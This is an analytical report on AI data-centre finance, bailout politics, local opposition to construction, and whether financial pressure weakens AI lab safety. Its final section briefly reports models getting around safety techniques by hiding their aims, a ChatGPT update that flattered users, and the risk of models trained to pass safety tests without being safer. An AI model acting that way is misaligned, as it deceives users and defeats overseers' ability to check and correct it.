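In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing sites. Companies and investors had pledged about €150 billion of the total, leaving about €50 billion in public money. The United Kingdom has promised up to about £2 billion for public computing by 2030 and offers developers faster planning decisions and grid connections in designated zones.

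China set up a third state chip fund in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) of registered capital, and a 60 billion yuan AI fund in 2025. These amounts are upper limits on what the funds can invest, and such funds usually invest their capital over many years. Some Chinese local governments also subsidise electricity for data centres. The state owns the largest banks, so it could quietly rescue a builder by telling those banks to extend the builder's loans.

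### A word that OpenAI took back

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that a federal "backstop" could help finance data centres. She withdrew the remark that night, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point" (Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*).

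The next day David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the country had at least five major labs and that if one failed, others would take its place. Hours later, according to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. On November 7 unnamed officials said a backstop was not being considered, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

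OpenAI had nevertheless asked for other help. In October it had urged the White House to extend manufacturing tax incentives to data centres. OpenAI could honestly want a tax credit, which a company receives even if it thrives, and reject a guarantee, which costs the government money only if the borrower fails. But it had also asked for loans and loan guarantees, which Altman said were for chip factories. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, was not reassured. In a letter published by the committee, she asked the White House to promise not to use taxpayers' money to prop up AI companies.

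Warren and three other Democratic senators wrote again on January 22, 2026, to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created after the 2008 crisis to watch for threats to the financial system. Their letter, also published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), asked the council to investigate AI debt formally and to make banks, insurers and private credit funds hand over data. It gave Bessent until February 13 to confirm that the investigation had begun.

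Part of the letter's argument is now out of date. It stressed that AI companies might have earned only $60 billion in 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone now have revenue run-rates of more than twice that. Its complaint about missing data remains valid, because supervisors still lack some information about indirect lending.

In October 2026, while technology shares were falling around the world, US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismissed the possibility of "systemic" risks from the AI boom (Ruberry (2026), in *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). A week later, the Democrats Greg Casar and Maxine Waters unveiled a House resolution against any rescue. It opposes emergency loans, capital injections and debt guarantees for insolvent AI firms, and for financial firms that lent to them (Casar (2026)). The resolution is nonbinding and would leave existing powers intact (Luckey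 (2026), in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*).

Opposition to a bailout crosses party lines. *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (Bolt, 2026) urged Republicans to oppose one too. In November, *No AI company is too big to fail* (Schiff, 2026) called on Congress to rule out a rescue before a crisis, after a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive cut the sector's value by $500 billion in six days.

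Some critics think a rescue has already begun. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) use the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser regulation. They count a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November as a covert bailout. That seems too broad, because faster permits don't repay a failed builder's lenders and could worsen a glut. Their stronger example is the Securities and Exchange Commission's decision in August to exempt some data-centre bonds from rules on packaged debt. The exemption makes the bonds easier to sell, so more institutions may own them if a tenant stops paying, and the case for an overt rescue would then be harder to resist.

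### What an expected rescue is worth

A government backstop can save a developer money even if the government never promises it or pays out. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion, has a 5% chance of defaulting each year, and would leave its lenders with a 60% loss if it defaulted. The lenders need about $300 million a year in extra interest to cover that risk. If they think there is an even chance that the government would repay them, they need only about $150 million, so the developer saves about $150 million a year.

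Something similar happened in March 2020, when the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy corporate bonds. Companies' borrowing costs fell sharply within weeks, before the Fed had bought any bonds. It eventually bought about $14 billion, less than 2% of the $750 billion it had said it could spend.

Cheap borrowing also changes which projects companies choose. Imagine that a company can build either of two $10 billion campuses, using $2 billion of its own money and $8 billion of debt. The safe one will certainly be worth $11 billion. The risky one has an equal chance of being worth $16 billion or $4 billion. (The example ignores ordinary interest.)

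| | Safe campus | Risky campus, no rescue expected | Risky campus, rescue expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repayment lenders demand | $8bn | $12bn | $8bn |
| Owners' average gain | $1bn | $0 | $2bn |
| Taxpayers' average loss | $0 | $0 | $2bn |

Without a rescue, lenders demand $12 billion for the risky campus because they will get only $4 billion if it fails, so the company builds the safe one. If lenders expect a rescue, they stop charging for the risk, and the company does better by building the risky campus. Economists call this risk shifting. The owners keep the gains, while most of the losses fall on lenders or, in this case, the public.

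Schiff suspects that AI investors are counting on a rescue, but the late-2025 prices for default insurance cited in the senators' January letter suggest that many were not. Insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt cost about $640,000 a year, compared with $34,000 for Microsoft's. If lenders would lose 60% in a default, CoreWeave's price implies roughly an 11% chance of default each year. Investors who were sure of a rescue would have paid almost nothing for that insurance. Some may still have hoped for one, since the price could have been even higher without that hope.

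### Banks, carmakers and chip suppliers

| | Banks, 2008 | Carmakers, 2008–2009 | Strategic suppliers, 2025–2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main reason | Fear that payments and lending would stop | Jobs, and parts makers that might fail too | Dependence on foreign chips and minerals |
| Public money | About $245bn of capital, plus far larger loans and guarantees | About $80bn | Up to $26.7bn |
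| Existing shareholders | Mostly kept diluted shares | Lost nearly everything at General Motors | Kept their shares, and Intel's rose |
| Main conditions | Dividends to the government and limits on pay | New managers, closed plants, lower labour costs, less debt | Few |
| Result for taxpayers | A profit on the capital | A loss of about $10bn | A large paper profit on Intel |

The bank rescue went far beyond the money Congress approved. Casar's resolution lists a Treasury guarantee for money market funds, a government guarantee for banks' debts, and the Fed's purchase of more than $1 trillion of mortgage bonds. Officials took several of these measures under powers they already had, so a future Congress might not prevent a rescue by refusing to vote for one.

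Congress narrowed those powers in 2010. The Fed can now make emergency loans to companies other than banks only through broad programmes, and not to save one insolvent firm. It probably couldn't lend to OpenAI alone. But with the Treasury's approval, it could again support the corporate bond market, which would help Oracle and Meta along with companies that have nothing to do with AI.

The carmakers' rescue saved factories but did not protect shareholders. General Motors went through bankruptcy with government loans, and the Treasury ended up owning about 61% of the new company. An AI developer could go through a similar process, in which a bankruptcy court cut its debts, its data centres kept running, and its lenders became the new owners.

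Some of the strategic suppliers weren't failing when the government invested. The Pentagon invested $400 million in the mining company MP Materials and guaranteed a minimum price for its rare earths because the US wanted an alternative to Chinese supplies. The same reasoning could apply to a chip maker long before it ran out of money.

### Would an AI company qualify?

Military use is probably the best argument for rescuing a lab. In Semafor's *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim argues that if officials believe winning an AI race against China is existential, public backstops are a natural result. But the Pentagon needs a working model, and it could get one without rescuing the lab's shareholders, either by paying a bankrupt lab to keep a service running or by switching to a rival's model. The government could also block a foreign buyer from acquiring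 the lab's models and chips.

Sacks's point about competition is good if a single lab fails because its rivals are better. It is much weaker if investors abandon the whole industry, since the remaining labs would also be short of money. A hyperscaler might then be the only buyer for a failing lab, and officials worried about monopoly might prefer to support the lab temporarily.

The threat of bank runs and of mass layoffs in the car industry made earlier rescues urgent, but labs have no depositors and employ far fewer people than carmakers did. If a lab failed, the harm to the public would come mostly through losses at its lenders and falling share prices. Governments are therefore much more likely to support a bank or an insurer than the lab that defaulted on its loans.

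Politics also counts against a rescue. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argue in *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* that Democrats could build a lasting majority by refusing one. But a rescue is easier to refuse before a crash. The House voted down the bank rescue on September 29, 2008, and US shares had their worst day in two decades. It approved an amended version four days later.

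The Trump administration has already shifted its position on protecting AI labs from liability. In September Bessent refused to give labs a "liability shield" against the damage their systems might cause, according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026). In November the White House urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents, which Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer say would protect AI developers. The November measure is narrower and its stated aim is to update old rules, so it doesn't fully reverse the September refusal. But the shift suggests that investors shouldn't treat an official refusal as final.

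### Could governments afford it?

The US could afford a limited rescue. If borrowers defaulted on 30% of the $1.1 trillion of AI debt that the Fed has counted, and lenders lost half of the defaulted amount, the loss would be $165 billion, or about 0.5% of GDP. Borrowing that much at 5% would cost the government around $8 billion a year in interest.

The other effects of a crash would cost the government much more. A 2% fall in GDP would reduce federal tax revenue by about $110 billion a year, and the government would also want to support households. With US public debt already at about 120% of GDP, investors might demand higher interest on all new government borrowing. BIS's *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline* (2026) warns that near-record debt leaves many governments less room to respond to crises, and that sharp falls in government bond prices may become more frequent.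 A $165 billion rescue would be much harder to finance during such a fall.

High debt might therefore rule out a generous stimulus but not a bailout. Guarantees are especially tempting to a government short of money because they cost nothing when announced.

### Conditions that would last

Casar's resolution would put AI firms through ordinary bankruptcy, give priority to pension holders, and make executives who broke the law or took excessive risks pay back their gains. These terms could discourage reckless borrowing, but they wouldn't make AI models safer. A government that lent to a lab could also require outside testing before each release, better protection against theft of its models, or a minimum budget for safety research.

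A government might struggle to enforce the conditions it attaches to a loan. Suppose it lends a lab $20 billion on condition that the lab holds back any model that fails an outside safety test. A new model fails, and fixing it will take six months. Without the expected revenue the lab may default, which would cost taxpayers $8 billion. Officials could avoid that loss by waiving the condition, while the harm from releasing the model is uncertain and might come after they have left office. A larger loan would give the government a stronger reason to waive the condition.

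Conditions attached to government support have not always lasted. Roytburg reported that when the government took its stake in Intel, it gave up its rights under an earlier $2.2 billion grant to reclaim money or share in profits. In June 2009 ten large banks repaid $68 billion of rescue money, partly to escape limits on pay. A lab that recovered could likewise repay its loan and drop the extra testing the loan required, just as its models were becoming more powerful.

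The conditions imposed on the carmakers worked better. In March 2009 the government rejected General Motors' first recovery plan, forced out its chief executive, and gave the company 60 days to produce a tougher plan. The ultimatum was credible because General Motors needed more money within weeks and officials had prepared for its bankruptcy. For an AI lab, the equivalent would be a loan paid out in stages, each after an outside test, and a plan to keep essential services running if the lab failed a test and the money stopped. Even then, safety is harder to check than a plant closure, and a lab under financial pressure might train its models to pass the tests without making them much safer.

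Governments would probably get better terms before a crisis, while labs can still raise money and officials can still refuse support. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining insurance, a fund shared by AI developers and government backstops to cover extreme harms from AI. Insurers would consider audits and safety tests when deciding whom to cover and what to charge. The plan covers damage to the public, so it wouldn't repay a data-centre lender. But it shows how a government could get safety commitments in return for support without first becoming a lab's largest creditor. The price of the backstop would have to rise with the danger, or it would encourage risk too.

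## Could voters and local governments stop the buildout?

A federal rescue would not help a developer whose town refuses to let it build. US local governments control most land use, and state commissions set most electricity rates. Many of them have become hostile to data centres over the past year. So far they have stopped some projects and delayed or moved others, but total construction has kept growing.

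### What residents object to

Residents complain about electricity bills, water, noise, lost farmland, tax breaks and the small number of permanent jobs. A $550 million project in Jay, Maine, would create more than 800 construction jobs but only about 100 permanent ones, according to a letter from the Maine governor's office (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026). That is one permanent job for every $5.5 million. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that the cost of Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres is approaching $3.3 billion.

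Virginia's legislative auditor found in 2024 that most data centres there used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more. Noise from cooling fans and on-site generators mostly bothers people who live close by. Developers have also made local officials sign non-disclosure agreements, so residents may hear about a project late and trust it less.

### Who pays for the grid

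A utility adds up the cost of its power plants and lines, plus a return for its investors. A state commission then divides the total among households, businesses and large industrial users, largely according to how much power each group uses when demand is highest.

Suppose a utility has grid costs of $1 billion a year and peak demand of 10 gigawatts. Two million households account for half of that demand. The utility then prepares for a data centre that will need 2 gigawatts.

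| What happens | Yearly grid costs | Each household pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No data centre | $1.0bn | $250 |
| It opens and adds $100m of yearly costs | $1.1bn | $229 |
| It opens and adds $400m of yearly costs | $1.4bn | $292 |
| The utility takes on the $400m, but the data centre never opens | $1.4bn | $350 |

A data centre can therefore lower bills if the grid has spare capacity, because more customers share the existing costs. The last row shows one way an AI bust could cost people who never invested in AI.

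There is evidence of both effects. A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that average inflation-adjusted electricity prices tended to fall between 2019 and 2024 in the states where demand grew most. But many of the largest AI sites opened after that period.

The best evidence that data centres raise bills comes from PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available in future years. Extra demand raises the price paid to all plants, including old ones. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $23 billion, roughly half the cost of the three auctions held between July 2024 and December 2025, to existing and planned data centres. That is about $115 a year for each person PJM serves, though businesses pay much of it. A data centre that paid for all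 its own power lines would still raise other people's bills by pushing up auction prices.

Data centres have almost certainly raised household bills in PJM's region. Their effect on bills elsewhere is less clear, because utilities have also spent heavily on ageing lines and on protection against storms and wildfires. Virginia's auditor found that data centres were covering their share of costs in 2024, but that growth in demand could still add $14–37 a month, adjusted for inflation, to a typical household's bill by 2040.

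### Counting blocked projects

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) found that local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in three months. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same period. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) gives a figure for all of 2025, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives one for the second quarter. Relae, a separate tracker, counts only cancellations that followed community pushback.

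| Tracker | Period | Projects | Planned investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data Center Watch, blocked or delayed | 2025 | No figure | $156bn |
| Data Center Watch, blocked or delayed | January–March 2026 | At least 75 | $130bn |
| Data Center Watch, blocked or delayed | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68bn |
| Relae, cancelled | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64bn |

Relae had counted only seven cancellations in the third quarter of 2025. McLaren reported that local governments formally refused seven of this year's 16 and ended four through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five.

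Data Center Watch's totals probably overstate what opposition has stopped, because they count a project delayed by a few months the same as one that has ended for good. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) pointed out that the tracker's first report also included projects held up by ordinary permitting, and some that companies had withdrawn and then proposed again nearby. Relae's count is narrower, so it's a better measure of how much has ended.

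### Moratoria, and what happened in Maine

A moratorium is a temporary ban on new permits, usually to give officials time to write rules. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*. Some acted before anyone had proposed a specific project, including Independence County, Arkansas, which adopted a moratorium through 2031 because of its limited water supply (Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*).

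Maine did not enact a statewide moratorium, although some reports say it did. The confusion probably comes from the word "enact", which can also describe the legislature's final vote on a bill, as it does in *Governor Mills vetoes bill to pause large-scale AI data center development* (2026), a press release from supporters of the bill. The bill, LD 307, would have stopped permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24. In her letter to legislators, which is in the state's records, she wrote that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted the project in Jay, where a paper mill closed in 2023. Five days after the veto, supporters failed to win the two-thirds majorities needed to override it, according to Kail in *Maine Legislature fails to reverse Janet Mills’ veto of data center ban*.

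Maine may still get a moratorium. Its incoming governor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause, and two legislators plan to propose new regulation in the session that began this month (Butts (2026), in *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers*).

In July, New York became the first state to impose a statewide data centre moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for new hyperscale facilities for up to a year. *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the legislature had already passed its own one-year moratorium, but she acted by executive order instead. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the halted development at $10 billion, a little over 1% of what Moody's expects six companies to invest this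 year.

Texas matters more because developers build much more there. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered a statewide pause on grid connections and an audit of projects this summer. Other states have become less eager to attract data centres. Bernard (2026), who tracks data centre bills for an environmental justice group, reports in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* that only 11% of the bills in the latest legislative sessions offered new or larger incentives, down from 32% in an earlier set.

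A pause doesn't settle who should pay for the grid. Turner Lee and West (2026), in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, argue that governments need to hold the companies accountable as well.

### What voters decided in November

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and chose to limit development in 40 of them. According to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), they approved five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoria, all binding. Nine of the 40 results were only advisory. In Janesville, Wisconsin, a developer had proposed an $8 billion campus on the site of an old car factory. Any project there costing over $450 million now needs voters' approval.

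These results don't show that 98% of American towns would vote the same way. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that residents' petitions had put 31 of the first 38 measures on the ballot. Most votes therefore took place where opponents were already organised. Still, several of the Ohio towns passed their limits with over 70% of the vote, which is hard to attribute to a few activists turning out. No state held a statewide vote. Backers of a proposed Ohio ban on data centres above 25 megawatts didn't collect enough signatures, but they are aiming for 2027.

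National polls were much closer a year ago. Heatmap, a climate news outlet, found in September 2025 that 44% of Americans would welcome a data centre nearby and 42% would oppose it. An Ipsos survey later that year found nearly half opposed, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* (2026). Opposition has probably grown since then.

For the first time since 1996, Democrats have won control of the commission that regulates electricity rates in Georgia. They gained two of its five seats in 2025, in elections where power bills were a central issue, and a third this November. Their majority can change how Georgia Power charges large customers, but it may struggle to undo earlier decisions. In December 2025, just before the first two Democrats took their seats, the commission approved almost 10 gigawatts of new power supply, mainly for data centres.

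Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has called for a pause in data-centre construction. Gina Hinojosa, who won in Texas, had urged Abbott to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. There is little reason to credit data centres with these victories, since Democrats gained seats across the country in an election dominated by the cost of living, and Data Center Watch found limited evidence in September that data centres consistently decide elections. The winners' promises about data centres matter more to builders, because the winners now have some power to keep them.

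### From a refused permit to a loan loss

The cost of a refusal depends mostly on when it comes. Lenders usually hold back construction money until a project has its main permits, so a developer that loses a zoning vote has mostly spent its own money and a small early loan. A later refusal can be far more expensive, for example if a half-built campus fails to get a permit for its gas turbines or pipeline.

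The construction loan and the tenant's lease both set deadlines for finishing the building. If the developer misses them, the lender may be able to stop paying out the loan and demand repayment, and the tenant may be able to leave. The developer had planned to repay the construction loan with a cheaper long-term loan, but few lenders will offer one on a building with no tenant. A guarantee of the tenant's rent may not help either, since the tenant may owe no rent until the building is ready.

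Suppose a campus will cost $4 billion, the average for the projects in Relae's count. The tenant will supply $2 billion of chips, and the developer will build the rest.

| | Town refuses zoning | Later permit comes a year late, tenant stays | Later permit comes a year late, tenant leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer has spent | $120m | $1.6bn | $1.6bn |
| Of which borrowed | $70m | $1.2bn | $1.2bn |
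| Site and equipment sell for | $45m | No sale | $900m |
| Developer loses | $50m | $96m in extra interest at 8%, and a year's rent | $400m |
| Lender loses | $25m | $0 | $300m, and any unpaid interest |

If all 16 of Relae's cancelled projects had followed the first column, lenders would have lost $400 million in total. The largest US banks alone have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the buildout, so early refusals do not threaten the financial system.

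Late refusals could cause financial trouble if many came at once. Oracle's campus in New Mexico, where the state blocked a gas pipeline, may be an early example of such a refusal. A long pause on grid connections could hold up dozens of sites in one state, and their loans might then fall due at about the same time.

Voters can also target the financing. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) describes a referendum scheduled for December 1 in which residents of Clarksville, Arkansas, would decide whether to uphold up to $55 billion of industrial development bonds for one data-centre project. In deals like this, the city issues the bonds and leases the site to the company, which makes agreed payments instead of paying ordinary property taxes. Rejecting the bonds could make the data centre more expensive but wouldn't ban it.

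Opposition also helps lenders to existing data centres, because each refused project means less competition, which keeps rents up. Relae's $64 billion a quarter would come to about $256 billion a year. If none of that investment moved elsewhere, the reduction would nearly match the $270 billion of excess spending implied by the BIS model's lower estimate. But town councils don't refuse the least profitable projects in particular, so this would be a very crude way to prevent a glut.

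### Towns that want them, and developers that pay

Some places have good reasons to approve data centres. The Jay project would reuse an abandoned mill's buildings and electrical equipment, and the town had worked on it for two years. Virginia's state auditor found that data centres provided 31% of one county's local revenue. That money can pay for schools without higher taxes on homes. But revenue from taxing the computers is less dependable than it looks, because they lose value quickly. If builders stopped replacing them, a county's income could fall within a few years.

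Developers have also begun to offer better terms. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, and not to ask for cuts in local property taxes. Binding rules are more reliable than promises like these. Since 2025, new large data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio have had to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests for connections then fell from 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many had been speculative.

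A rule like this protects households from the outcome in the last row of the grid table, but it adds another fixed cost for the developer. If the tenant left, the developer would still owe the utility, and the developer's lenders might recover less.

TechRadar reported in mid-2026 that some developers were suing over rejected projects and had started to win. A court victory may save a project, but it is unlikely to reduce local opposition, and officials who approve unpopular projects can face recall elections.

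### Does construction stop or move?

So far, voters and local governments have mostly delayed projects or pushed them elsewhere. North America's main markets had record construction in the first half of 2026, and only 1.4% of their capacity was vacant, according to the property company CBRE's account of its own report (Vincent, 2026). Towns seem to expect projects to move. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre just across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota.

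Moving a project gets much harder as more places refuse. Suppose a developer applies to one town at a time, and each refusal delays it by nine months. If half of all towns refuse, it can expect one refusal and a nine-month delay before it finds a site. If 80% refuse, it can expect four refusals and a three-year delay. By then, a chip bought at the start would be more than halfway through a five-year life. Developers can shorten the wait by applying to several towns at once, but that also gives opponents more projects to fight.

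State decisions are harder to avoid. In the first half of 2026 Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia, long the world's largest data-centre market, in capacity under construction. Opposition and power shortages in Virginia probably both contributed. Georgia now has a governor-elect who wants a pause and a utility commission under new control, so developers who moved there may soon have to look for sites elsewhere.

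Local opposition alone will probably slow the buildout and make it more expensive, but not stop it. Companies need only a limited number of very large sites, and some towns still want them. Long pauses in both Texas and Georgia would be a much more serious obstacle, especially if they covered projects that had already borrowed most of their money.

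## Does financial pressure make companies less careful about safety?

Financial pressure probably makes companies somewhat less careful about safety, but the best evidence comes from airlines and ordinary workplaces. AI labs face this pressure because they have promised to pay for much of the compute that developers are building, and they owe the money even if they hold back a model. At the leading labs, the effect of financial pressure is hard to separate from the effect of pressure to keep up with rivals.

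### When the owners have nothing left to lose

Suppose a lab owes $100 million and would be worth $80 million if it finished its safety tests before release. If it rushed the release, it would have a 30% chance of being worth $200 million and a 70% chance of being worth $20 million.

| Expected value | Lab waits | Lab hurries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole lab | $80m | $74m |
| Owners' share | $0 | $30m |
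| Lenders' share | $80m | $44m |

Hurrying destroys $6 million of value on average, but the owners gain $30 million because the lenders bear the loss when hurrying goes wrong. The same risk shifting can lead a developer to build a risky campus when its lenders expect a rescue. Here the lenders can't protect themselves by charging more, because they have already lent the money.

If the bad outcome also did $50 million of harm to people outside the lab, the average harm would be another $35 million. The victims could sue, but a lab with $20 million of assets and $100 million of debt couldn't pay them in full. Its owners would already have lost their whole investment, so the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't deter them.

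Debt alone doesn't create this incentive. If waiting made the lab worth $150 million, the owners would keep $50 million after repaying the debt, and they would rather wait. They would hurry only if waiting made the lab worth less than $130 million.

The leading labs seem to be far from that point. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion when it filed confidentially for a share sale, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Compute contracts can act like debt, but shareholders with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake have a lot to lose from a disaster. The example better describes a weaker lab that is running out of money.

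### Airlines and injured workers

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the finances and safety records of 35 large passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Less profitable airlines had higher rates of accidents and less serious incidents, especially among the smaller airlines. But flying was not clearly more dangerous in years when profits were low across the industry. Devra Golbe's 1986 study of US airlines found no clear link between profits and safety.

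A later study suggests that airlines are most likely to have accidents when their profits are close to their goal. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that every 10% of distance from the goal, above or below, went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. If that effect compounds, an airline 30% away from its goal would have about 20% fewer accidents than one exactly on target. Madsen doubts that managers consciously trade safety for profit, but small savings may be more tempting when they would be enough to meet a target.

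Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel used federal injury records and found that companies that just met or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts had higher workplace injury rates than companies that missed the forecasts or beat them comfortably, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, provide the best evidence that a company's finances affect its safety. They found that injury rates rose with debt and after unexpected drops in cash flow, and fell after unexpected increases. They used several methods to separate causation from correlation, which makes their evidence stronger than a simple comparison of rich and poor companies. They also found that companies lost substantial value when injuries rose, so some companies seem to cut safety even when this hurts their shareholders.

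Wardlaw said in Canadian Occupational Safety's *Debt linked to workplace injuries* that companies short of cash often pay their lenders at the expense of "softer claims". A loan payment is due on a specific date and in a specific amount, but the benefit of repairing a machine is uncertain and may take years to appear.

The lenders in the risk-shifting example would want the lab to wait, but lenders don't always make companies safer. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplaces became less safe after companies broke the conditions of their loans, because this gave lenders more say over how the companies were run and led to pressure to cut costs. A lender can oppose a gamble that could ruin the company and still approve of a smaller safety budget.

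However, Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw found that injury rates fell after private equity firms bought companies, even though these buyouts usually add debt. One explanation is that the companies no longer had to please stock market investors every quarter.

Financial pressure probably weakens safety at AI labs in the same way, because a lab can skip a month of testing without anything going wrong or outsiders finding out. But the size of the effect at airlines and factories can't be used to estimate its size at AI labs. Airlines had decades of accidents to count and detailed government rules to follow, whereas the worst AI accidents that researchers worry about haven't happened. A factory also pays for many of its own injuries through lost work and compensation, while an AI model could do most of its harm to people who have no connection to the lab.

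The findings about targets may be more relevant to a rich lab than those about debt. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who will compare its results with forecasts every quarter.

### Anthropic's bills and what it told investors

Anthropic's commitments of about $900 billion run until 2045, so the total is a poor measure of how much pressure the company is under now. About $69.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). If revenue stayed at October's annual pace of $81 billion, Anthropic would have about $11 billion left after those payments for staff and everything else.

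Nearly a quarter of the commitments depend on conditions or come with a right to cancel, for example if a supplier can't finance its site. Only $4.3 billion of that falls due in the first year, so Anthropic can't do much to reduce its bills soon. But the $146.6 billion it had available in September would cover the year's commitments twice. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's November share sale, the largest on record, raised another $81 billion. Some of that may have gone to existing shareholders.

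OpenAI probably has less room. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion. In November 2025 Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, more than three times its current annualised revenue, although his figure is now over a year old. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, found no debt in its accounts and only $46 million of capex in a quarter. Both are low largely because other companies build and finance its data centres.

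A company that sells shares to the public must publish a prospectus describing what could cost investors money. Anthropic's has 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to a chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The length is weak evidence of caution, because warnings also protect a company against lawsuits from disappointed shareholders.

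EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth. As an example, Anthropic said it had put off training a new model for more than a month to make the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, harder to steal. It also warned that its directors' duties to the public may conflict with shareholders' interests. These warnings should make future delays easier, since shareholders will find it hard to argue that they didn't know about these risks.

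Anthropic also warned that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company said its ability to measure how well models follow its intentions "may decline as a result". If so, a lab would have to spend more on testing to have the same confidence in its models.

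In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to rivals if it fails. A company that believes this has a strong commercial reason to hurry, even with over $100 billion in the bank.

### Loosened and tightened promises

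Labs' safety policies describe what the labs will do as their models become more dangerous. The table separates what is known about three important changes to these policies from what one might infer.

| Change | Stated reason | Documented finances | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, April 2025: may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards | The rival's release may already have changed the risks | Heavy losses, but a new funding round of up to $40bn | Mainly competition |
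| Anthropic, February 2026: drops its promise to pause if safety falls behind | Some safeguards may be impossible unless the whole industry acts | $30bn raised that month, with growing compute needs | Mainly competition, though a pause had also become more expensive |
| Anthropic, November 2026: sets a higher standard before training its next model | To improve security and alignment | $81bn share sale that month | Concern about faster progress, public criticism and enough cash to wait |

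OpenAI attached conditions to its change. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Still, under a rule like this, the least careful lab can influence how careful the others are.

Days earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, down from months. People familiar with the testing blamed competition, while OpenAI said that automation had made it more efficient, and both could be true. Later that month OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, then withdrew it within days. It later admitted that it had released the update partly because users in trials liked it, even though some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off. It also said that concerns about a model's behaviour could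 block future launches. In this case a commercial signal clearly outweighed a safety concern, but the signal was the model's popularity, and no one has shown that OpenAI's finances played a part.

Anthropic made a smaller change in May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4. It stopped requiring its security to withstand theft by employees who already had access to the systems that handle model weights. The timing suggests that the launch date mattered, but little connects the change to a shortage of money.

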